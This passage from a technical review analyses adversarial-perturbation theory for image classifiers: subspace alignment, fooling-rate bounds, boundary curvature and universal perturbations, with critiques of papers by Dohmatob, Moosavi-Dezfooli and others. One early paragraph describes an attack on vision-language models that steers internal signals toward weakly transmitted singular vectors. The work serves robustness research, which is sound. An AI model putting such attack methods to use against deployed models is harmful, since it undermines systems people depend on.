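These networks are old or small by current standards. I found no measurement from 2025 or 2026 of how concentrated the boundary normals are for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Two papers from 2026 are closely related, but they report singular values of something other than boundary normals.

*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* covers a vision transformer and two convolutional networks, with both ordinary and adversarial training. For 1,000 images, it compares the singular values of each image's colour channels before and after an attack, and finds that the attack mostly changes a small subset of them. This apparently describes the structure of a single perturbation, with each channel treated as a matrix of pixels, so it would not show that different images share directions. For example, a perturbation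 that changes one pixel has rank 1 as a matrix, but if a different pixel changed in each image, the perturbations would be mutually perpendicular and would need one direction per image.

*On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. The paper cites the shared subspace of normals as background, but its attack uses the singular vectors of weight matrices inside the models. The attack also steers the internal signals towards the singular vectors with the smallest singular values, which the layers transmit most weakly.

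### From the captured share to a guaranteed alignment

The singular values give only an average over inputs, but an attacker also needs to know how many inputs have a usable alignment. Let η(x) be the unit gradient at x. Dohmatob and colleagues call a subspace V viable with parameters α and δ if the alignment ‖Π_V η(x)‖ is at least α for at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs. They count only inputs on the positive side of a two-class boundary, and they allow V to be random. For example, if α = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the alignment is at least 0.5 for at least nine out of ten of these inputs.

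Their Theorem 1 connects this property to the captured share s_k. For any α whose square is below s_k, the span of the top k singular vectors has an alignment of at least α on a share of inputs no smaller than

(s_k − α²)/(1 − α²).

The proof is short. Let M be the uncentred second-moment matrix of the unit gradients, with eigenvectors v₁, v₂, … and eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, and let Z be the alignment of a gradient η with the span of v₁, …, v_k. By Pythagoras,

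Z² = (v₁·η)² + … + (v_k·η)².

The average of (vⱼ·η)² over the inputs is vⱼᵀMvⱼ, which equals λⱼ. The average of Z² is therefore λ₁ + … + λ_k, or s_k.

Let an indicator equal 1 when Z is at least α and 0 otherwise. The indicator is always at least (Z² − α²)/(1 − α²). If Z is below α, the fraction is negative and the indicator is 0. If Z is at least α, the indicator is 1, and the fraction is at most 1 because a unit vector's projection cannot be longer than 1. Over the inputs, the average of the indicator is the share with alignment at least α, and the average of the fraction is (s_k − α²)/(1 − α²). The share is therefore at least (s_k − α²)/(1 − α²), which proves the theorem.

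With s_k = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the guaranteed share is 0.65/0.75, or about 87%. Other values follow in the same way:

| Captured share s_k | Alignment at least 0.25 | Alignment at least 0.5 | Alignment at least 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 7% | no guarantee |
| 0.5 | 47% | 33% | no guarantee |
| 0.7 | 68% | 60% | 31% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 87% | 77% |

The theorem assumes nothing about the network or the data, and s_k alone cannot give a better guarantee. For example, suppose 87% of the gradients lie entirely inside the subspace and the other 13% have an alignment just under 0.5. The captured share is then about 0.9, but only 87% of the inputs pass the threshold of 0.5.

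The bound is pessimistic for most distributions. Dohmatob and colleagues tested an untrained network with 784 inputs, one layer of 100 hidden units and random weights. A rough calculation, not in their paper, gives its captured share for k = 1. Each hidden unit is either on or off, and the gradient at x is the sum of the weight vectors of the units that are on, each multiplied by its output weight. About half the units are on for any given input, but which half varies. Random weight vectors in 784 dimensions are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so the cosine between the gradient and the same sum taken over all 100 units is about √(1/2), or 0.71, for almost every input.

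A single direction thus captures about half of the squared length, and the other half is spread over about 100 directions. With s₁ = 0.5 and α = 0.5, the theorem guarantees that at least 33% of the inputs pass, but nearly all of them do. The example also shows that gradients can share a strong common direction before the network has learned anything.

In practice, the main difficulty is estimating s_k. Singular vectors fit the sample that produced them better than they fit new inputs, so the share measured on the sample overestimates s_k. For example, if the attacker decomposed 1,000 random unit vectors in 150,528 dimensions, the top 100 singular vectors would capture a little over 10% of the squared length of those vectors, but only about 0.07% for new random vectors. Dohmatob and colleagues explicitly set aside how well the sample's top eigenvector approximates the true one.

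The attacker can fix this by computing gradients at fresh inputs and averaging their squared projections onto the subspace. This gives each gradient's alignment, so the attacker can also count how many exceed α. The theorem is needed only when the attacker knows the eigenvalues but not the individual alignments.

### Comparison with a random subspace

A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space typically has an alignment of √(k/d), which is about 0.026 for k = 100 and d = 150,528. By a lemma of Dohmatob and colleagues, the alignment is at least √(k/d) − t with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²d/2). For t = 0.01, the alignment is therefore at least 0.016 with probability about 99.9%.

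Drawing a different random subspace is unlikely to raise the alignment much. In their 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues restate an earlier lemma that bounds the squared projection from both sides. For the same k and d, it puts the alignment between about 0.020 and 0.032 with a probability of at least 98%. A random subspace would need 37,632 directions, a quarter of all the dimensions, to reach a typical alignment of 0.5.

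If 100 singular vectors had a captured share of 0.9, their average squared alignment would be about 1,350 times that of the random subspace. The 0.9 is illustrative, because none of these papers reports a captured share for an ImageNet network. A share of 0.01 would still be about 15 times the random value, but the typical alignment would be only 0.1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing at α = 0.1 or above. Singular vectors can therefore align with the boundary normals much better than random vectors do and still give the attacker a weak subspace.

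A random subspace has the advantage that its alignment with the boundary normal is almost the same for every input, whatever the network, and finding it requires no gradients. A gradient subspace, by contrast, can contain some normals completely and be perpendicular to others.

### What the top singular vectors are optimal for

The span of the top k singular vectors has the highest average squared alignment with the gradients of any k-dimensional subspace. Take any k-dimensional subspace V, and let cⱼ be the squared length of the projection of vⱼ onto V. The average squared alignment of V is then the sum of cⱼλⱼ over all j. Each cⱼ is between 0 and 1, and they add up to k. The average alignment is therefore largest when cⱼ is 1 for the k largest eigenvalues and 0 for the rest, which is the case when V is the span of v₁, …, v_k.

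The top singular vectors span the subspace with the highest average squared alignment with the gradients, but a different subspace may reach a given alignment threshold on more inputs. Suppose 60% of the unit gradients point along one axis and the remaining 40% along a second, perpendicular axis. The top singular vector is the first axis, with an average squared alignment of 0.6. The diagonal between the two axes has a lower average, 0.5, but an alignment of 0.71 with every gradient. If the attacker needs an alignment of 0.7, the diagonal works for all the inputs and the top singular vector for only 60%. Raising an alignment from 0.71 to 1 increases the average even though the attacker doesn't need it, and that increase can outweigh a drop to 0 on other inputs.

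The decomposition of unit gradients also does not account for the margins. In the same example, suppose the boundaries are flat, the margins are 10 for the first group and 1 for the second, and the budget is 2. Moving along the first axis flips no inputs, because the first group is too far from its boundary and the second group's normals are perpendicular to the movement. The second axis has a lower average alignment, but moving along it flips the entire second group if the attacker can choose the sign for each input.

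When there are many classes, the captured share also misses some attack directions, because each input contributes only one row to the matrix, usually the normal to its nearest boundary. An ImageNet photograph has 999 rival classes, and a perturbation nearly perpendicular to the nearest boundary's normal may still move the photograph across another boundary a little further away. The captured share counts such directions only if they also appear among the nearest normals of other photographs.

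## From alignment with the normals to a fooling rate

An input changes label only if the attacker can reach the decision boundary from it without leaving the subspace V or exceeding the budget. The distance to the boundary within V depends on the margin and the alignment at the input, and on how the gradient changes along the way. Dohmatob and colleagues bound this distance for two-class classifiers under two different assumptions about that change, and each bound yields a lower bound on the fooling rate. The formulas below follow the version published in 2023. One formula in the 2022 preprint has the alignment in the wrong place, which would make the fooling rate on a flat boundary independent of the alignment.

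Take an input x with a positive score, margin m and alignment a. The fastest way to lower the score inside V is to step against the projected gradient Π_V ∇f(x). At the start of the step, the score falls by a‖∇f(x)‖ per unit of distance. If that rate never changed, the boundary would be m/a away, as for the linear classifier. With a margin of 1, that is a step of 2 at an alignment of 0.5 and about 39 at 0.026, the figure for 100 random directions in ImageNet's input space. (Worked numbers like these are illustrations and do not come from the paper.)

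### Nearly constant gradients

The first assumption is that the gradient hardly changes near x. For some distance R and some number θ, moving x by at most R changes the gradient by a vector no longer than θ. Such a change can slow the fall of the score by at most θ per unit of distance. After a step of length s, no longer than R, the new point x′ therefore satisfies

f(x′) ≤ f(x) − s(a‖∇f(x)‖ − θ).

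The right-hand side reaches zero at s = f(x)/(a‖∇f(x)‖ − θ). Suppose the alignment is at least α and the gradient is at least β long. Dividing the numerator and the denominator by ‖∇f(x)‖ then gives

distance to the boundary inside V ≤ m/(α − θ/β).

This holds if α is larger than θ/β and the resulting distance is at most R. The ratio θ/β limits how much the gradient can change relative to its length. It stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by a constant, as it should, since that leaves every label unchanged.

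A weakly aligned subspace tolerates much less change in the gradient. With a margin of 1, raising θ/β from 0 to 0.02 increases the guaranteed distance from 2 to about 2.1 at an alignment of 0.5, but from 39 to about 167 at an alignment of 0.026. At the weaker alignment, there would be no guarantee at all if θ/β were 0.03.

The bound is conservative because it treats the whole change in the gradient as working against the attacker. Only the component along the step matters, so changes perpendicular to the step don't slow the attack.

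### Gradients that change in proportion to distance

The second assumption lets the gradient change by any amount, provided that it does so gradually. A constant L, called the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, limits the change to L times the distance moved. The rate at which the score falls can then drop by at most Ls after a distance s. Adding up these losses over the step gives

f(x′) ≤ f(x) − ps + Ls²/2,

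where p = a‖∇f(x)‖ is the initial rate. The right-hand side is a parabola in s, with its lowest point at s = p/L and a value there of f(x) − p²/(2L). The bound guarantees a crossing only if this value is zero or less. In terms of the margin, the condition is

m ≤ a²‖∇f(x)‖/(2L).

If the condition holds, the parabola first reaches zero at

s = 2f(x)/(p + √(p² − 2Lf(x))).

The square root is never negative, so s is at most 2f(x)/p, which equals 2m/a. If the alignment is at least α and the margin is at most α²‖∇f(x)‖/(2L), the attacker therefore reaches the boundary within a distance of 2m/α.

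The factor of 2 keeps the formula simple, but the full factor is needed only when the margin is at its permitted maximum. An input with half that margin is at most 1.17 m/a from the boundary. On a flat boundary, L is zero and the distance is exactly m/a, so the simplified bound gives twice the required budget.

Networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid, and bounded weights have a finite L, though it may be large. A ReLU network has no finite L. Its hidden units output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. For these networks, only the bound for nearly constant gradients is available.

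### When alignment also limits the attack

Both bounds guarantee that the boundary is close enough. For a convex score function, Dohmatob and colleagues also prove that it cannot be too close. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so for every perturbation v in V,

f(x + v) ≥ f(x) + ∇f(x)·v ≥ f(x) − a‖∇f(x)‖‖v‖.

To reach the boundary, the attacker needs f(x + v) to be zero or less, so ‖v‖ must be at least m/a. The published proof covers only steps along the projected gradient, but the inequality holds for every direction in V.

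If the alignment is at most α̃ for every positive input, the fooling rate at budget ε is therefore no higher than the share of positive inputs with m ≤ α̃ε. On a flat boundary, this upper bound equals the lower bound. For other convex functions, the guaranteed distance and the minimum distance for a given input differ by at most a factor of 2 if the margin is small enough for the guarantee to apply.

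Across many inputs, the lower and upper bounds can be much further apart. The lower bound uses an alignment that most inputs exceed, and the upper bound uses the highest alignment of any input, α̃. These two alignments are nearly equal for a random subspace. But if a gradient subspace contains the normal at even one input, α̃ is 1, and the upper bound is no tighter than the bound for an attacker not restricted to a subspace.

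Neural networks are generally not convex functions of their inputs, so the boundary can be much closer than m/a. For example, let the positive region be the inside of the unit disc, with f(x) = (1 − ‖x‖²)/2. At (0.1, 0), the score is 0.495 and the gradient has length 0.1, so the margin is 4.95. An attacker moving outward along the first axis reaches the boundary after a distance of only 0.9.

### The disc from outside

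Now let the negative region be the unit disc, with f(x) = (‖x‖² − 1)/2, and let the attacker move only along the first axis. The gradient at x is x, so L = 1. The following figures are again calculated for illustration.

| Starting point | (0.9, 0.9) | (0.9, 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.244 | 0.359 |
| Alignment with the first axis | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Largest margin the guarantee allows | 0.318 | 0.285 |
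| Distance if the gradient were constant, m/a | 0.344 | 0.567 |
| Guaranteed distance, 2m/a | 0.689 | none |
| Actual distance along the axis | 0.464 | never reaches the disc |

From (0.9, 0.9), the attacker enters the disc after moving 0.464, when the first coordinate has fallen to √0.19, or about 0.436. This distance lies between 0.344, the minimum for convex functions, and 0.689, the distance guaranteed to be enough. A step of 0.344 would leave the attacker at about (0.556, 0.9), still outside the disc.

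The second starting point is slightly higher, and its alignment is still 0.63, far above that of a typical random direction in a large input space. But the horizontal line through it passes above the disc, so no budget is large enough to reach the disc. As the attacker moves left, the gradient turns towards the vertical, and at (0, 1.1) it is perpendicular to the permitted axis.

An attacker who can use every direction does not have this problem. Dohmatob and colleagues cite a classical result from optimisation theory that requires no limit on L: if the gradient has length at least β throughout the positive region, the boundary is at most f(x)/β away. This is because the attacker can keep turning to follow the gradient, which lowers the score by at least β per unit of distance. At (0.9, 1.1), the bound is 0.51, and the actual distance to the disc is 0.42. Within a subspace, a long gradient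 is not enough, because its projection onto the subspace can shrink to zero before the attacker reaches the boundary.

The guarantee is even weaker for elongated regions. For an ellipse with half-axes of 1 and 0.1, the natural quadratic score, (x₁² + 100x₂² − 1)/2, has L = 100, and its shortest gradient outside the ellipse has length 1. The simplest form of the guarantee, which only requires a margin of at most αε/2, holds for budgets up to αβ/L, which is α for the disc and α/100 for the ellipse.

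### The bounds on the fooling rate

To get from single inputs to a fooling rate, suppose that V is viable, so that at most a share δ of the positive inputs have an alignment below α. Suppose also that at most a share γ have gradients shorter than β. Every other positive input flips if its margin is small enough for the budget. Writing P(·) for the share of positive inputs that meet a condition, Dohmatob and colleagues obtain

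fooling rate ≥ P(m ≤ (α − θ/β)ε) − δ − γ, for nearly constant gradients and ε ≤ R,

fooling rate ≥ P(m ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ, for Lipschitz gradients and ε ≤ αβ/L.

If the attacker draws V at random, the bounds apply to the average fooling rate over the draws. Beyond the largest permitted budget, the bounds stop rising but remain valid, since a larger budget never lowers the fooling rate the attacker can achieve.

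For example, if a gradient subspace has a captured share of 0.9, the theorem on viable subspaces in the same paper gives δ = 0.13 for α = 0.5. With θ/β = 0.1, γ = 0.02 and a budget of 5, the first bound covers margins up to 2. If 90% of the positive inputs have margins that small, the attacker flips at least 75% of the positive inputs.

Subtracting δ and γ allows for the worst case, in which the poorly aligned inputs and those with short gradients are the ones close to the boundary. An attacker with held-out inputs can avoid this subtraction by computing m/(a − θ/‖∇f(x)‖) for each input and counting the results within the budget. This count is never below the first bound and uses no threshold α.

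Dohmatob and colleagues say that the bounds depend only on the distributions of the model's predictions and gradients, which anyone with access to the model can estimate on held-out data. The margins and alignments can be estimated this way, but the constants θ, R and L are harder to obtain because they concern gradients at all the points around an input. Both derivations would still work if the constants held only along the attacker's path, but measurements at a few points on that path do not prove that they hold in between.

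### How the bounds compare with real attacks

Dohmatob and colleagues tested the bounds on several networks. Two were small ReLU networks with 784 inputs and one layer of 100 hidden units, which took simulated Gaussian vectors labelled according to a single coordinate. They left one at its random initial weights and trained only the output layer of the other. They trained all layers of a third network, LeNet, on MNIST in the standard way. They also tested a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and an adversarially trained LeNet.

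In the random-subspace experiments, LeNet classified images as 0 or 8. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small gradient steps and returns to the permitted set of perturbations whenever a step leaves it. For the singular-vector experiments, the researchers split MNIST into ten problems, each separating one digit from the rest, and perturbed a separate test set along the top eigenvector computed from 1,000 unit gradients.

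The plots show measured fooling rates above the predicted lower bounds in every case. For the top eigenvector, the fooling rate rises quickly with the budget. PGD can miss perturbations that exist, so the true fooling rates in the random subspaces are at least as high as the measured ones. The predicted bound also held for the adversarially trained LeNet, whose fooling rate was only slightly lower. The bound uses that network's own margins, so it accounts for any growth in them.

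To draw the predictions in these plots, Dohmatob and colleagues set θ to zero and R to infinity, saying that these values work for their experiments. A classifier meets those conditions exactly only if its gradient is the same everywhere, which makes it linear. The plotted lines therefore show what a linear classifier with the measured margins would do, and are not guarantees for the networks shown. The networks do at least as badly, which is evidence that their boundaries are flat enough for the linear estimate or bend in the attacker's favour.

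The paper is not quite consistent about how tight its bounds are. The introduction describes them as close to the actual fooling rates, but the appendix says they may be too conservative to give accurate estimates for random subspaces on neural networks. The appendix attributes this gap to using only first-order information and says it disappears for half-spaces and ellipsoids. The disc example contradicts the claim about ellipsoids, because the first-order distance from (0.9, 0.9) is 0.344 and the guarantee is 0.689, but the true distance is 0.464. The paper does not quantify the gap in any experiment.

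A rough calculation for the untrained network, again not from the paper, shows how large the gap can be and where it comes from. One direction has an alignment of about 0.71 with almost every gradient of this network. If the output weights sum to about zero, the scores are roughly Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.58, and the gradients have a length of about 0.71. The margins of the positive inputs are then distributed like the absolute value of a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 0.83. With a budget of 2, or 7% of a typical input's length, the attacker flips every positive input with a margin below 1.41, which is about 91% of them.

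If the attacker knows only the captured share of this direction, about 0.5, the theorem on viable subspaces gives δ = 0.5/(1 − α²). The best α is about 0.5, for which 77.4% of the margins are small enough and δ is 66.7%, so the guaranteed fooling rate is about 11%. Nearly all of the gap between 11% and 91% comes from replacing the individual alignments with their average, and very little from treating the boundary as flat.

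If the alignment of a random subspace is √(k/d), the fooling rate should depend on ε and k only through ε√(k/d), so a larger subspace dimension k can make up for a smaller budget ε. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested this on larger, fully trained networks with many classes in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*. They ran PGD inside random subspaces on a small convolutional network for MNIST, a ResNet9 for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. They used 10,000 validation images for the ImageNet network and drew a new subspace for each image.

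For ℓ2 budgets, the curves for different values of k nearly coincided when plotted against ε√(k/d). An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions thus needs about ten times the budget of an unrestricted one. For ℓ∞ budgets, the curves coincided when plotted against εk/d, so the same attacker needs about 100 times the budget. Godfrey and colleagues derive both rules from a linear two-class classifier. The general rule multiplies an ℓp budget ε by (k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. It held less well for p = 1.

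Their measure of success differs slightly from the fooling rate because it counts every image that ends up with the wrong label, including those the network misclassified without the perturbation. The ResNet50 had an accuracy of about 73%, so its curves start at about 27% with no perturbation. This difference in measure does not affect whether the curves coincide. A more important limitation is that all the subspaces were random, so the experiments do not show whether the linear dependence on alignment also holds for a gradient subspace.

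### Which networks the proofs cover

The bounds hold for any two-class classifier that meets their conditions. Dohmatob and colleagues show that ReLU networks meet them when the hidden weights are random or nearly so. The networks' inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d, so an input has length 28 when d is 784 and about 388 for an ImageNet picture. A perturbation whose length does not grow with d therefore becomes tiny compared with the input as d increases.

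Their first corollary covers networks of any fixed depth at initialisation, and those in the random features regime, where training adjusts only the output layer. As the networks get wider, θ/β tends to zero, so the gradients become nearly constant over the relevant distances. At initialisation, the margins are also bounded by a constant. A subspace whose alignment does not shrink with d then has a fooling rate of order 1 − δ for every budget above some fixed size.

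The corollary requires widths far beyond those of any real network. It assumes that the narrowest layer has at least on the order of (log D)^(40M) units, where D is the width of the widest layer and M is the number of layers. If M is 2, all the layers have equal width and the unspecified constant is 1, no width between 3 and about 10²¹⁵ qualifies. A supporting lemma appears to need an even higher power. The corollary therefore describes a limit, and the agreement found in a network with 100 hidden units is an experimental result.

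The second corollary allows some training of the hidden layer, but only in two-layer networks in the lazy regime, where training barely moves the hidden weights from their random starting values. Relative to its initial length, each hidden unit's weight vector changes by at most an amount of order one over the square root of the layer's width, or about 1% in a layer of 10,000 units. The network can still learn because many small changes add up in the output, but its hidden units respond to nearly the same patterns as before training.

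For such networks, Dohmatob and colleagues take four constants from earlier work. With high probability over the initial weights, the score is at most c₂ in absolute value, the gradient is at least c₃ long, and a step of length c₁ or less changes the gradient by at most c₄. The margin is then at most c₂/c₃. Substituting these values into the bound for nearly constant gradients shows that every input with alignment at least α flips once the budget reaches

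(c₂/c₃)/(α − c₄/c₃).

The published corollary omits the division by α − c₄/c₃, so its budget is too small. The correct budget must also be at most c₁, and α must exceed c₄/c₃. The paper gives no values for the constants, and if c₄ were as large as c₃, no subspace would meet the condition on α.

Dohmatob and colleagues say they cannot yet extend the theory to fully trained networks. Their results on LeNet and ResNet are therefore empirical observations, as are those of Godfrey and colleagues. Dohmatob and colleagues also leave the extension to more than two classes for future work and expect it to be non-trivial.

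For a single input, part of the extension to several classes is simple, although neither paper carries it out. The attacker can apply the two-class bound to each score difference, and the shortest guaranteed distance is an upper bound on the distance to a label change. The hard part is showing that the same small subspace aligns well, for most inputs, with at least one suitable score difference.

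*Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* gives a first-order analysis for several classes, but treats each input separately. It derives the same linear step as DeepFool, except that the step is always towards the class with the second-highest score, whose decision boundary is not always the nearest. If two rival classes trail the predicted class by 1 and 2, and their score differences have gradients of length 1 and 4, the margins are 1 and 0.5, so the lower-scoring rival is closer. The paper also shows that each gradient step lies in the span of at most C score gradients, where C is the number of classes. This span can differ between inputs, so the result does not give a fooling rate for a shared subspace.

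*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) uses a different argument to prove that trained two-layer ReLU networks can be vulnerable. It studies which of the solutions that fit the training data gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, tends to reach. In some settings, the trained network is vulnerable to small ℓ2 perturbations even though a robust network would fit the same data. The same perturbation works for every example in the training set.

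*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves a related result for data that form clusters with little correlation between them. The perturbation is again the same for all inputs apart from its sign, so the attack lies in a one-dimensional subspace. It works on every two-layer network that training might converge to, and making the network wider does not prevent it. The theorem does not require the weights to stay near their starting values, so it applies beyond the lazy regime, but it covers only two-layer networks and data with this cluster structure.

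In a third setting, the data determine the weak directions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) shows that when training data lie in a low-dimensional subspace of the input space, standard gradient methods produce networks with large gradients perpendicular to that subspace. Small perturbations in those directions then change the output. An attacker could find these directions without singular vectors, but they span a large space, with 734 dimensions if the data occupy 50 of 784.

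This vulnerability also depends on the network's activation function. Min and Vidal (2024) return to clustered data in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* and replace the ReLU with a polynomial version. They prove that gradient flow then trains a two-layer network to generalise well and withstand small adversarial perturbations.

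## Boundary curvature and what the shared directions encode

A change in the gradient can help the attacker, although the bounds in the previous section assume that it always hurts. If the decision boundary bends around an input, a perturbation that would run parallel to a flat boundary may cross the curved one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) argue that this bending explains universal perturbations better than correlated normals do. They prove one theorem for flat boundaries and another for curved ones. For simplicity, both theorems assume that every input is at distance 1 from the boundary, so the lengths below are multiples of that distance.

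### Correlated normals on a flat boundary

Let r(x) be the minimal perturbation of x. The flat model assumes that if a vector v has a component of at least 1 along r(x), in either direction, then x + v or x − v has a different label from x. This has to hold for every v up to some length ρ. Suppose also that an m-dimensional subspace has an alignment of at least 1 − ξ with r(x) for almost every input. If the model holds up to

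ρ = √(em)/(δ(1 − ξ)), where e is about 2.718,

then some vector no longer than ρ changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of the inputs, provided the attacker can choose its sign for each input.

The proof takes v to be a random vector of length ρ in the subspace. For any given input, v has a large enough component along the normal with probability at least 1 − δ. A random v therefore works for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs on average, so some v must work for at least that fraction.

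With m = 100, ξ = 0 and δ = 0.2, the formula gives a length of about 82. For random noise in all 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet picture, it gives about 3,200. Correlated normals therefore reduce the length by a factor of about 39. However, the theorem only concerns a shared direction, while a universal perturbation also has a fixed sign.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues consider the flat model only a partial explanation, because the normals of deep networks span more dimensions than there are classes, which makes ρ large. This shows only that the guarantee is weak, since a large upper bound on the length does not rule out a much shorter vector that works.

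### A boundary that bends around the input

Let z = x + r(x) be the point where the minimal perturbation r(x) meets the boundary, and let v be some other direction. The plane through z that contains r(x) and v, called a normal section, cuts the boundary along a curve. The curvature at z is one over the radius of the circle that best fits this curve there. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the curvature positive if the curve bends around the input and negative if it bends away.

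Let F be the rival class's score minus the current class's score, and let H be the Hessian of F at z, the matrix of its second derivatives. For a direction v tangent to the boundary, the curvature is

κ(z, v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖),

a standard formula that Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, also use.

Suppose that, in some normal section, the region with x's label lies inside a disc of radius R that touches the boundary at z. A step perpendicular to r(x) has an alignment of zero with the normal, so it would never reach a flat boundary. But it leaves the disc after a distance of √(2R − 1), or about 9.9 for R = 50, and it does so in both directions. (R cannot be less than 1, because the far side of the disc would then be closer to x than z is.)

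The theorem for curved boundaries requires an m-dimensional subspace in which at least a share 1 − β of the directions have a bend of this kind, for almost every input. It assumes nothing about the normals. If κ now stands for 1/(2R), there is a single vector, sign included, of length at most

√(2 log(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

that changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of the inputs. For R = 50, m = 100 and δ = 0.2, the length is about 31. The perpendicular step accounts for 10 of this, and the rest allows for vectors that point partly away from the boundary. The proof again uses random vectors, so it predicts that most vectors of this length in the subspace will work as universal perturbations.

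The preprint's drawing shows a disc of radius 1/κ, but its inequality mistakenly omits the usual factor of one half on the second-order term, which gives a radius of 1/(2κ). The inequality that defines the curved model is also reversed, although the proof uses the correct one.

### The measurements of 2017

To find such a subspace, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used LeNet and 100 CIFAR-10 training images. They computed the Hessian at each image's boundary point, projected it onto the tangent directions, averaged the results and kept the leading eigenvectors. These eigenvectors span the second-order counterpart of a gradient subspace. On validation images, the average curvature over random directions in the subspace was clearly positive as long as the subspace was small.

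They also plotted normal sections of the boundary for LeNet and CaffeNet, an ImageNet network. The boundary bent strongly around the inputs along universal perturbations from their earlier algorithm, which does not use curvature, but was nearly flat along random directions. For CaffeNet, they gave only these plots, not curvature values.

On LeNet, random vectors from the curved subspace changed the labels of nearly 85% of the validation images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs to fool the network on most images. The earlier algorithm did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images instead of 100. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that curvature governs a network's vulnerability to universal perturbations.

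Positively curved directions are unusual. Fawzi and colleagues computed the boundary's principal curvatures near each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two networks, LeNet and NiN. These curvatures are the eigenvalues of the projected Hessian divided by the gradient's length. Most were close to zero, and the rest tended to be negative, so on average the boundary bends slightly away from natural images.

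These measurements do not fully check the theorem's assumption. The curvature at z describes the boundary only near z, but the theorem assumes that the bend persists out to the full length of the perturbation. The theorem's condition also covers second derivatives along r(x), which a tangent curvature does not include. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not divide the average curvature they plot by the gradient's length, so doubling all of a network's scores would double the plotted value without moving the boundary. The sign of that value is therefore more informative than its size.

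### What each explanation predicts

The disc lets us compare alignment and curvature directly. The table shows how far a step with a given alignment must go to reach the boundary from an input at distance 1 from it. The curved boundaries are circles of radius 50, one curving around the input and one curving away from it. The values are illustrative calculations, not results from the papers.

| Alignment of the step | Flat boundary | Bends around the input | Bends around the input, opposite step | Bends away from the input |
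|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 9.9 | 9.9 | never |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.2 | 16 | never |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.9 | 51 | 2.1 |

At an alignment of 0.5, the attacker needs a step of about 2 regardless of the curvature. A direction with high alignment and little curvature is therefore a good attack direction, as w is for a linear classifier. At an alignment of 0.1 or less, the curvature determines whether the step reaches the boundary. With strong positive curvature, even a direction with zero alignment can reach it.

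This suggests that the two explanations apply to different attackers. Even if a 100-dimensional subspace contains every normal, a random vector from it has an alignment of only about 0.1 with each one, so an attack that uses one such vector for all inputs relies heavily on the boundary's curvature. An attacker who searches the same subspace separately for each input can align each step fully with that input's normal, so curvature of this size hardly matters.

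The 85% fooling rate is some evidence for curvature. If each input had a single flat boundary, random vectors with a fixed sign would fool the network on at most half of the inputs on average. But CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so flat boundaries on opposite sides of an input could also produce a higher rate. The lower fooling rates of random vectors from the span of the leading normals are also consistent with the table.

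The curved directions are considerably aligned with the normals, which makes the comparison less clean. Fawzi and colleagues merged the most curved directions at 100 training images and took the 200 leading singular vectors. Adversarial perturbations had an average alignment of 0.64 with this subspace for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN, compared with 0.25 for random noise. Alignment alone could account for the short vectors in the fooling test. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 coordinates, so if ten curved directions had an alignment of 0.3 with the normals, a random vector from their span would typically have a component along each normal about five times as large as random noise of the same length would. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do not report this alignment for the subspace they used.

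Reversing the perturbation is a better test, because a first-order effect on the score changes sign and a second-order effect does not. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, followed class scores along highly curved directions and found roughly symmetric curves. For example, adding and subtracting one direction both made a CIFAR-10 network classify images of other classes as "frog", which a purely linear effect cannot do. Networks trained on MNIST may be an exception. Jetley and colleagues suggest this is because MNIST digits always have the same contrast, whereas a bird in a photograph can be darker or lighter than the sky behind it, so a network for photographs has to ignore the sign of the contrast.

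### Objections and a newer test

Dohmatob and colleagues object that the 2017 theory defines curvature through the closest boundary point to each input, which makes its conditions hard to verify in practice. The objection is reasonable, because DeepFool only approximates this point, as Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found when they measured it. Dohmatob and colleagues instead start from the gradient at the input, which is easy to compute, but one of their bounds uses a Lipschitz constant that is no easier to measure than curvature. They also object that the 2017 theory requires the subspace to align with the gradients everywhere, but only the flat theorem requires this, not the curved one.

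The networks of 2017 are ReLU networks, which are piecewise linear, so the curvature of their boundaries is either zero or undefined. Jetley and colleagues explain that the published curvature values come from differences between gradients at nearby points, so they in effect describe a smoothed version of the boundary.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, avoid this by training networks with smooth activation functions. They also argue that the earlier curvature formulas are wrong, and test them on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal one over the radius r. The test shows less than they claim about one of these formulas, from a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues. A sphere in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, but the formula produces an n × n matrix with an extra eigenvalue of zero, which belongs to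 the normal direction. Counting that zero as an error of 1/r and averaging over n values gives an error of 1/(nr). For r = 1, this is 0.5 when n = 2 and 0.1 when n = 10. These are exactly the errors they report, so the other n − 1 values must be right.

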